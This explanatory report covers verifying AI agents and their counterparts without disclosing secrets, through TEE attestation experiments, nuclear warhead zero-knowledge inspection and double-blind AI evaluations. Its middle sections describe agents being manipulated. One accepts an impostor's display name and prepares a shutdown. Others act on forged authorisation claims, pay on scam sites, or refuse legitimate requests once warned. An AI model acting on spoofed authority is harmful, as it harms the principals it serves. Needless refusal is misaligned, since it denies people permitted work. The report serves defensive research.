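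| | Human or institution | AI model | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Staff and methods | The model's judgement, even when a policy tries to manipulate it | The stated property and the proof software | The checking program |
| **Truthful report** | Honesty and resistance to bribes | The model's honesty, and evidence that the agreed model and prompt ran | Hard mathematical problems and properly chosen public numbers | The chip maker's keys and the security of the machine |
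| **Secrecy** | Discretion, before and after the verdict | No memory and no output except the verdict | The commitment and proof reveal nothing more, in some schemes only while certain problems stay hard | The hardware's isolation and a program that releases only the verdict |
| **No stake, equal treatment** | Fees, ownership and friendships | The developer's interests and the model's family | A property that is fair to both sides | The interests of the chip maker and host, and a program that is fair to both sides |
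| **How both sides can know** | Track record, audits and published verdicts | Tests of the same model before use | Each side checks the proof | Each side checks the attestation and reads the program |

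## Do today's AI agents weigh evidence about an inspector correctly?

An honest inspector helps an agent only if the agent can tell a real verdict from a forged one. An agent built on a language model receives both as text in its context window, which is all the model can read when it works out a reply. Bottazzi and Park (2026) point out in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that the model's computation is identical on an ordinary server and inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Another program has to check an attestation's signature and report the result to the model as text, and anyone who controls the context could write the same text.

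The agent also can't use evidence that is no longer in its context. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent on the chat service Discord that had become suspicious of a stranger posing as its owner. The stranger then used the owner's display name in a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. The agent accepted the name and began preparing to shut down the system. Its instructions could have included the owner's permanent user ID, which a stranger can't copy by changing a display name.

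### Confidential talks in Diplomacy

Bottazzi and Park came to this problem through an experiment that didn't go as expected. They were studying Stephenson and colleagues' proposal that agents negotiate inside a TEE that deletes everything if they fail to agree. They first built an app that matched people by their private profiles, but the profiles varied too much to score the results consistently.

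Bottazzi and Park then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and give their orders simultaneously. The game involves no chance, and the secrets worth protecting are the players' plans. The researchers compared ordinary negotiation between language models with a version in which nothing would leak unless the players reached a formal pact. They expected the protection to produce more and stronger alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly.

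Bottazzi and Park suspect the models didn't recognise that they were protected. They give no figures for the trial, though, and other explanations are possible. For example, if failed talks leave no trace, players may have less to build on in the next round.

### The attestation experiment

To test their suspicion, Bottazzi and Park had a language model act as the agent of an inventor. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of the invention, and the seller's agent had to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. Every prompt included a summary of why disclosure is safe inside a TEE. The rest of the prompt set up one of four conditions:

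1. The agent was not in a TEE, and its messages might leak.
2. The agent was in a TEE, with no evidence beyond the statement itself.
3. The prompt made the same claim, and the agent had to call a verification tool before replying. The tool reported a valid attestation.
4. Everything was the same as in condition 3, except that the tool reported a failed attestation.

The experiment tested ten models on ten inventions in all four conditions, five times each, for 2,000 runs in total. In a separate call, Claude Opus 4.6 compared each reply with a list of the invention's secret details and scored how much the reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

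| Model | No TEE | Claim only | Pass | Fail | Reliance index for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 | 0.47 |
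| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 | −0.81 |
| **Average** | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 | |

In the theory behind the arrangement, a seller should disclose everything in a secure TEE and nothing without one. On average, the models' behavior was far from this. An unverified claim that the TEE was secure, which a liar could make just as easily, raised disclosure by 0.142, while a passing attestation added only another 0.023. A failing attestation reduced disclosure to 0.091, well below its level when the agent knew it had no protection.

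The average effect of a pass was small, but it varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much after a pass as it did when given only the claim. Seven of the ten models disclosed more, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less.

The last column is what Bottazzi and Park call the attestation reliance index. It compares the effect of a pass with the effect of the claim:

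index = (pass − claim only) / (|claim only − no TEE| + |pass − claim only|).

For GPT-4o, the claim raised disclosure by 0.750 − 0.629 = 0.121, and the pass then changed it by 0.219 − 0.750 = −0.531. The index is −0.531 / (0.121 + 0.531), or about −0.81. The index is near 1 when the model responds almost entirely to the attestation and near 0 when it responds almost entirely to the claim. It is negative when a pass makes the model disclose less.

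The index doesn't measure how well an agent uses an attestation. Grok 3 has the highest score because the claim hardly affected it, but even after a pass it disclosed only 28 per cent of the invention. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a middling score and disclosed 79 per cent.

A second index covers failing attestations, with the sign reversed so that a positive number means less disclosure. It was positive for all ten models, ranging from about 0.60 to 0.98. Bottazzi and Park conclude that language models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. Their claim about detecting danger is a little too strong, since GPT-5.2 still disclosed 44 per cent of the invention after a failed attestation.

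### How far to trust these results

A sensible agent should react more strongly to a fail than to a pass, because a dishonest host may fake a pass but hardly anyone has a reason to fake a fail. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the host is honest, and that an honest host always produces a pass while a dishonest one fakes a pass 80 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the probability of honesty only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent, while a fail reduces it to zero. This asymmetry could explain much of the average pattern, but not why three models disclosed less after a pass.

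The experiment's design may explain some of that. Only the agents in conditions 3 and 4 had to run a check before replying, so the measured effect of a pass includes the effect of that instruction, which may have reminded some models of the danger or distracted them. At least half the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash after a pass scored 0, but the experiment scored only one reply to the buyer. A model that used this reply to report the check and would have disclosed the details later would have scored 0. The comparison between a pass and a fail is cleaner because only the tool's result differed, and every model disclosed more after a pass.

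Bottazzi and Park used no TEE, and their attestations were fixed text. A model would also receive a real attestation as text, so this matters less than it might seem. In a real deployment, they couldn't have scored the replies, because nobody outside the TEE can read them.

A bigger problem is that disclosure is only a proxy for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. The buyer asked for everything in its first message, before offering any terms, so an agent could be sure the TEE was secure and still hold back details as a bargaining tactic.

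GPT-4o was already old at the time of the experiment, and newer models have since replaced the others tested. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models, so the individual scores are weak evidence of how an agent would behave today. However, later studies of newer models have found related problems.

### Signatures, labels and bare assertions

Several 2026 studies tested how agents treat credentials and assurances from other agents. In one experiment in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents read a claim that someone had approved an action, such as a payment. The text was the same whether the claim was true or false, so the models could not have detected the false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the action on a false claim 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim came from an authenticated agent with delegated authority.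 The increase was similar for true claims. This shows how much a credential can influence a model even when it provides no information about whether the claim is true.

Models can also react to irrelevant details. In another of the group's tests, Nemotron 3 Super chose the action in 50 per cent of cases when a false claim was unsigned. Adding metadata that conferred no authority raised this to 83 per cent, while showing a verified identity lowered it to zero.

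Proving who an agent is can even make matters worse. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, agents that divide a task among other agents. Each orchestrator had four helpers, one with a harmful goal. When truthful labels showed which helpers belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, it obtained the harmful helper's response in 25.9 per cent of tasks. With the labels reversed, this rose to 74.6 per cent. In the paper's examples, the models behind the labels changed too, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

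Mao and colleagues then tried attesting the identities, using only one orchestrator model, MiniMax M3, in three software set-ups. The harm score rose in all three, from 17.6 to 24.1 in the worst case and by 0.2 in the mildest. The attested identities were genuine but unrelated to which helper had the harmful goal. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measures, although the harm score still rose slightly in two set-ups.

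A warning can also be lost before it reaches the agent that needs it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked models to approve or refuse risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each model read a note, marked "UNVERIFIED", that another agent had described the action as authorised. Hu then removed the mark and the other agent's name, leaving only the statement that the action was authorised.

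| Model | Approval with the mark | Approval without it | Approval when marked "VERIFIED" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6% | 98.5% | 100% |

These models treated a bare assertion almost exactly like a verified one. The mark can also disappear by accident. When Hu had models shorten such notes for storage in an agent's memory, they lost the mark's meaning in 36 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. "The seller says it passed inspection, but nobody has checked" could easily become "the seller passed inspection" before the buyer's agent makes a decision. Telling the models not to trust unverified claims helped some of them, but others stayed vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests. Most of the models in the study were small.

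Newer models often fail to act on signs of fraud that they can recognise when asked. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites, including their fake trust seals and reviews, and had agents based on six models carry out ordinary tasks on them. Depending on the model, the agents paid or took some other harmful final step on 11 to 35 per cent of the sites. When asked directly whether each site was a scam, the same models recognised 88 to 100 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took a harmful final step on 35 per cent of the sites but identified 98 per cent as scams when asked. A one-sentence warning made agents harder to deceive, but they also completed fewer tasks on legitimate sites.

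### Leaving the check to ordinary code

An agent can use ordinary code, rather than its language model, to check whether a signature is valid. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave four models invalid proofs of authorisation. GPT-5.4 requested the forbidden action in 0.8 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, but Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 per cent. Ordinary code then checked each proof and blocked all these requests, as its design guaranteed.

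In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this could decide whether cooperation is possible. Suppose an agent ignored failing verdicts as often as Nemotron ignored invalid proofs (52.1% of the time). A counterpart that failed inspection and defected would average 1 + 4 × 0.521, or about 3.08, more than the 3 it could get by cooperating. If code forces the agent to defect after every fail, that counterpart gets only 1, and an honest one does better as long as the agent cooperates after more than a third of passes. Cooperation can therefore survive an agent that often disregards passes much more easily than one that often disregards fails.

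The inventor's agent could use the same approach. Ordinary code could check the attestation before adding the invention to the model's context, so the model couldn't leak the invention in response to a false claim of security. If the attestation passed, the code could send the buyer a prepared description itself, so an overly cautious model couldn't withhold the details.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a more general system for checking messages between agents. Each claim carries records that the sending agent can't write or alter, and the receiver's code classifies the claim as proven, unproven or failed in about a millisecond. A claim that rests only on the sender's word never counts as proven. In Ghosh's own test, which included 712 false messages, the system rejected 626, let 76 through labelled as unproven, and wrongly accepted 10. All 10 cited something that had been true earlier, such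 as a software test that passed before someone changed the code. Because the classification is separate data, it can stay attached to the claim when a model summarises the message, as Hu recommends.

The code can establish that a record is authentic, but not that the signer was honest. Zhu and colleagues note that if a payment needs signatures from two of three managers and an attacker controls two of them, a false approval will pass the gate. Ghosh also excludes the sender's intentions, which no record of past events can prove.

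Someone still has to decide how much to trust a valid signature. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that, for an attestation, this depends partly on how recent the list of approved software is. A principal can settle such questions in advance by specifying which chips and firmware its agent may accept, how old an attestation may be, and the most valuable secret the agent may disclose.

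It is harder to write a rule for whether the certified property is the one that matters. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, notes that signatures and account credentials don't show what an agent can do, what its principal has authorised or which policies it follows. *πCreds* (2026) points out that confirming attested code is safe normally requires publishing it, which owners of proprietary agents won't accept. Like Shumailov and colleagues, it proposes having a trusted language model examine the private material, which would leave the judgement to a different model.

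When the agent's own model has to judge the evidence, the results from *ScamWorld* suggest asking it to do so as a separate question, before it starts on the deal. This would still produce some mistakes, since some models labelled up to 9 per cent of legitimate sites as scams.

Principals should also test the specific model they plan to use. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put two models in the same auction, whose rules made honest bidding the best strategy. One model followed the theory's predictions almost perfectly, and the other hardly followed them at all. A principal could run its agent through practice deals with valid, invalid and missing attestations, and count how often it cooperates in each case.

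## What have arms control and AI audits shown about inspection without disclosure?

Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear warheads. Under a treaty to dismantle them, inspectors would have to confirm that each warhead they are shown is real. But a warhead's design is a closely guarded secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries to build nuclear weapons.

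The traditional solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures an object's radiation, compares the result with agreed limits and shows only a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail. Plutonium emits gamma rays whose energies depend on its isotopes, so a device can check whether an object contains weapons-grade plutonium and whether it holds more than an agreed amount. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 but never used them under a treaty.

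Even a passing result reveals some information about a warhead. Suppose a warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the minimum to pass is 3.9 kilograms, a pass gives inspectors a close lower bound on the true amount. A minimum of 1 kilogram reveals much less, but a dummy with 1.1 kilograms would also pass.

The host and the inspectors also find it hard to agree on who should build the device. The host may fear that a device supplied by the inspectors has a hidden memory that records the full measurement, while the inspectors may fear that one supplied by the host has a hidden switch that turns the light green for a dummy. The inspectors can't settle the matter by examining the device afterwards, because the host won't let them take it away once it has measured a warhead.

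Britain and Norway responded by designing a device together. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a radiation measurement device built around the 6502, a processor from 1975. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, few enough to examine, and its designers had no reason to sabotage future warhead inspections.

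### Comparing warheads without measuring them

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that never records the secret. It compares a candidate warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

1. The host privately prepares two sets of neutron detectors. These contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics. The host preloads each detector with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent from forming there.
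2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the candidate.
3. A neutron source shines through each object, adding more bubbles to the detectors behind it.
4. The inspectors count the bubbles. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector should show the same total as an empty detector with nothing in front of it.

For example, suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300. The host preloads the detector with 700, bringing the total to 1,000. Where the warhead is thicker, it might let through only enough for 100, so the host preloads 900. The total is the same at both spots, so the inspectors see a blank image. A dummy that let through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles at the first spot would bring that detector to 1,100.

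Random variation could still reveal the secret. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17, the square root of 300. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, inspectors could infer the 300 by repeating the measurement and seeing how much the total varied. The host therefore varies the preload randomly in the same way, so the total varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, whatever the warhead lets through.

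A host with a dummy could preload one set of detectors to match it. This works only if the inspectors happen to put that set behind the dummy, a one-in-two chance. With new detectors each round, the host would get through ten rounds undetected about once in 1,000 attempts.

The method protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest and careful. If the objects differ or the detectors are slightly misaligned, the totals no longer match and the image shows where. A genuine object that fails by mistake could therefore reveal part of its design. Software inspections can avoid this by keeping the details of a failure inside the sealed machine.

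Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* by firing 14-million-electronvolt neutrons through patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes. The totals matched expectations for the correct pattern but not for clearly different ones. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tested a related method that identifies isotopes with a beam of photons of up to 2.52 million electronvolts and disguises the signal with a foil whose composition the inspectors don't know. The method distinguished stand-ins containing uranium from hoaxes containing lead. Both experiments show that the physics works on simple objects, but neither involved a warhead or a host trying to cheat.

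### Sealed tests of AI models

AI companies and their outside evaluators have a similar conflict. A company wants to protect its model's weights, while an evaluator wants to keep its test questions out of the company's training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested a solution with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. Each side provided a mock version of its secret material, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, which both sides read and approved. A trusted execution environment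 (TEE) on Microsoft's cloud then received the actual model and questions, both encrypted, ran the model on the questions, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

Nothing in this trial was secret. GPT-2, which anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Both sides could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. They also relied on Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the attestations. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer, the computation and the return of the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

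In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a later test that involved a real secret, the weights of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

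The code was secret here too, so neither side could read all of the other's. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code, and that software check that these parts use only approved functions. For example, adding two arrays of numbers would be allowed, but opening a network connection would not. The other side then knows the hidden code can't send its data out, but not what the code computes.

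Google could not fully apply this method, because Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system from its source to confirm its measurement, because each build uses private signing keys. Google, the company under test, also owned the computers, wrote the uninspected code, and used its own services to sign and check the attestation. This arrangement protects well against accidental leaks into training data, but much less against a company determined to read the questions.

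The model's answers left the machine, and AVERI's staff decrypted and scored them. This did Google little harm, because its customers can get answers from the same model. A negotiating agent's answers could reveal its pricing rule, so the TEE would also have to score them and release only a pass or a fail.

### What states could build in five years

Harack (2026) wrote in *AI Verification* in April that the method from the 2024 trial could be applied at scale immediately. That looks optimistic, since the trial with real secrets still depended on uninspected code. Harack also thinks such hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its makers did not design it to withstand a determined great power.

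*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines what it would take to verify agreements between states. It makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. Its 2025 estimates include the following.

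| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Data centres could be inspected without disclosure only if states installed special-purpose verification hardware in them and built a neutral data centre that all sides had checked. In one design, the hardware publishes cryptographic commitments to a state's computations as they happen. The state later brings the underlying data to the neutral data centre, where a program checks the data against the commitments, tests whether the computations followed the rules and releases only the result.

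The work would take an estimated five years from when states commit to it, if they do. Two companies whose agents trade with each other face weaker attackers than states do and could start with existing hardware. But they would gain little from a neutral site built for treaties unless its owners let them use it.

### Letting human inspectors in

AI companies have given outside evaluators much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which also study AI models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The Anthropic column also draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs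 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six METR employees use internal tools, with company equipment and workspace | Each assessor works within an agreed scope |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| **Publication** | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

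Human inspectors protect secrets by following rules. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes an evaluator with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Such rules make leaks less likely, but the researchers still remember what they saw.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

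This is close to a verdict without disclosure, and the UK Parliament found it hard to use. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing material could help competitors, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A second trusted reader would make the verdict easier to check but, like an extra inspector on a panel, would increase the risk of a leak.

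METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic is some evidence of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A statement about redactions can also reassure readers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report noted.

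An inspector of agents could have the same right to flag redactions. Besides "pass" and "fail", it could announce "pass, but the principal withheld evidence that mattered". A cautious counterpart could treat this as a fail, so a principal would gain nothing by hiding evidence of a planned betrayal. This would hurt honest principals with real secrets, unless the inspector could examine the withheld evidence inside a sealed machine.

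### What changes when the object is software

Matching an item to a reference is the hardest part of a warhead inspection and can require neutrons and preloaded detectors. For software, comparing hashes quickly shows whether two files are identical. But knowing exactly which file an agent runs doesn't make it obvious what the agent will do, whereas a warhead's physical make-up largely determines what it is. Inspectors of agents also need a reason to trust the reference, because if they approved a policy with a hidden flaw, every exact copy would pass.

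Copying makes an AI agent harder to control than a warhead after inspection. Inspectors can seal a warhead and watch it until workers take it apart, and the owner can't make another without scarce nuclear material. But a principal can copy a certified agent in seconds, alter the copy and send that to negotiate. The closest equivalent to nuclear material is the computer chip, which Harack and colleagues consider easier to control than data or algorithms. Counting chips can limit how much computing a state does, but it can't restrict which of two small programs a seller runs.

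Being able to repeat tests on AI agents helps both inspectors and dishonest principals. An inspector can restart an agent from the same state and try thousands of situations, whereas every warhead measurement takes time and equipment. A dishonest principal can rehearse just as often against any test it has a copy of. Arms inspectors rarely have to worry about this, because a host must build a dummy warhead before it can try one out.

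Joint approval should be much easier for agents because they work faster. Human work took up about 96 per cent of the time in the 2024 trial, and agents could read and approve a short checking program in seconds. Harack points out that such a program also has an advantage over human inspectors, because both sides can examine every byte of it and make sure that it keeps no information it doesn't need.

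Some leaks also do less damage because software is easy to change. A country can't quickly redesign its warheads if an inspector discovers a weak point, but a seller can change its lowest acceptable price the same day. The seller can't as easily replace an expensive trained network or a trading method that a competitor has already copied, so these need protection closer to what warheads get.
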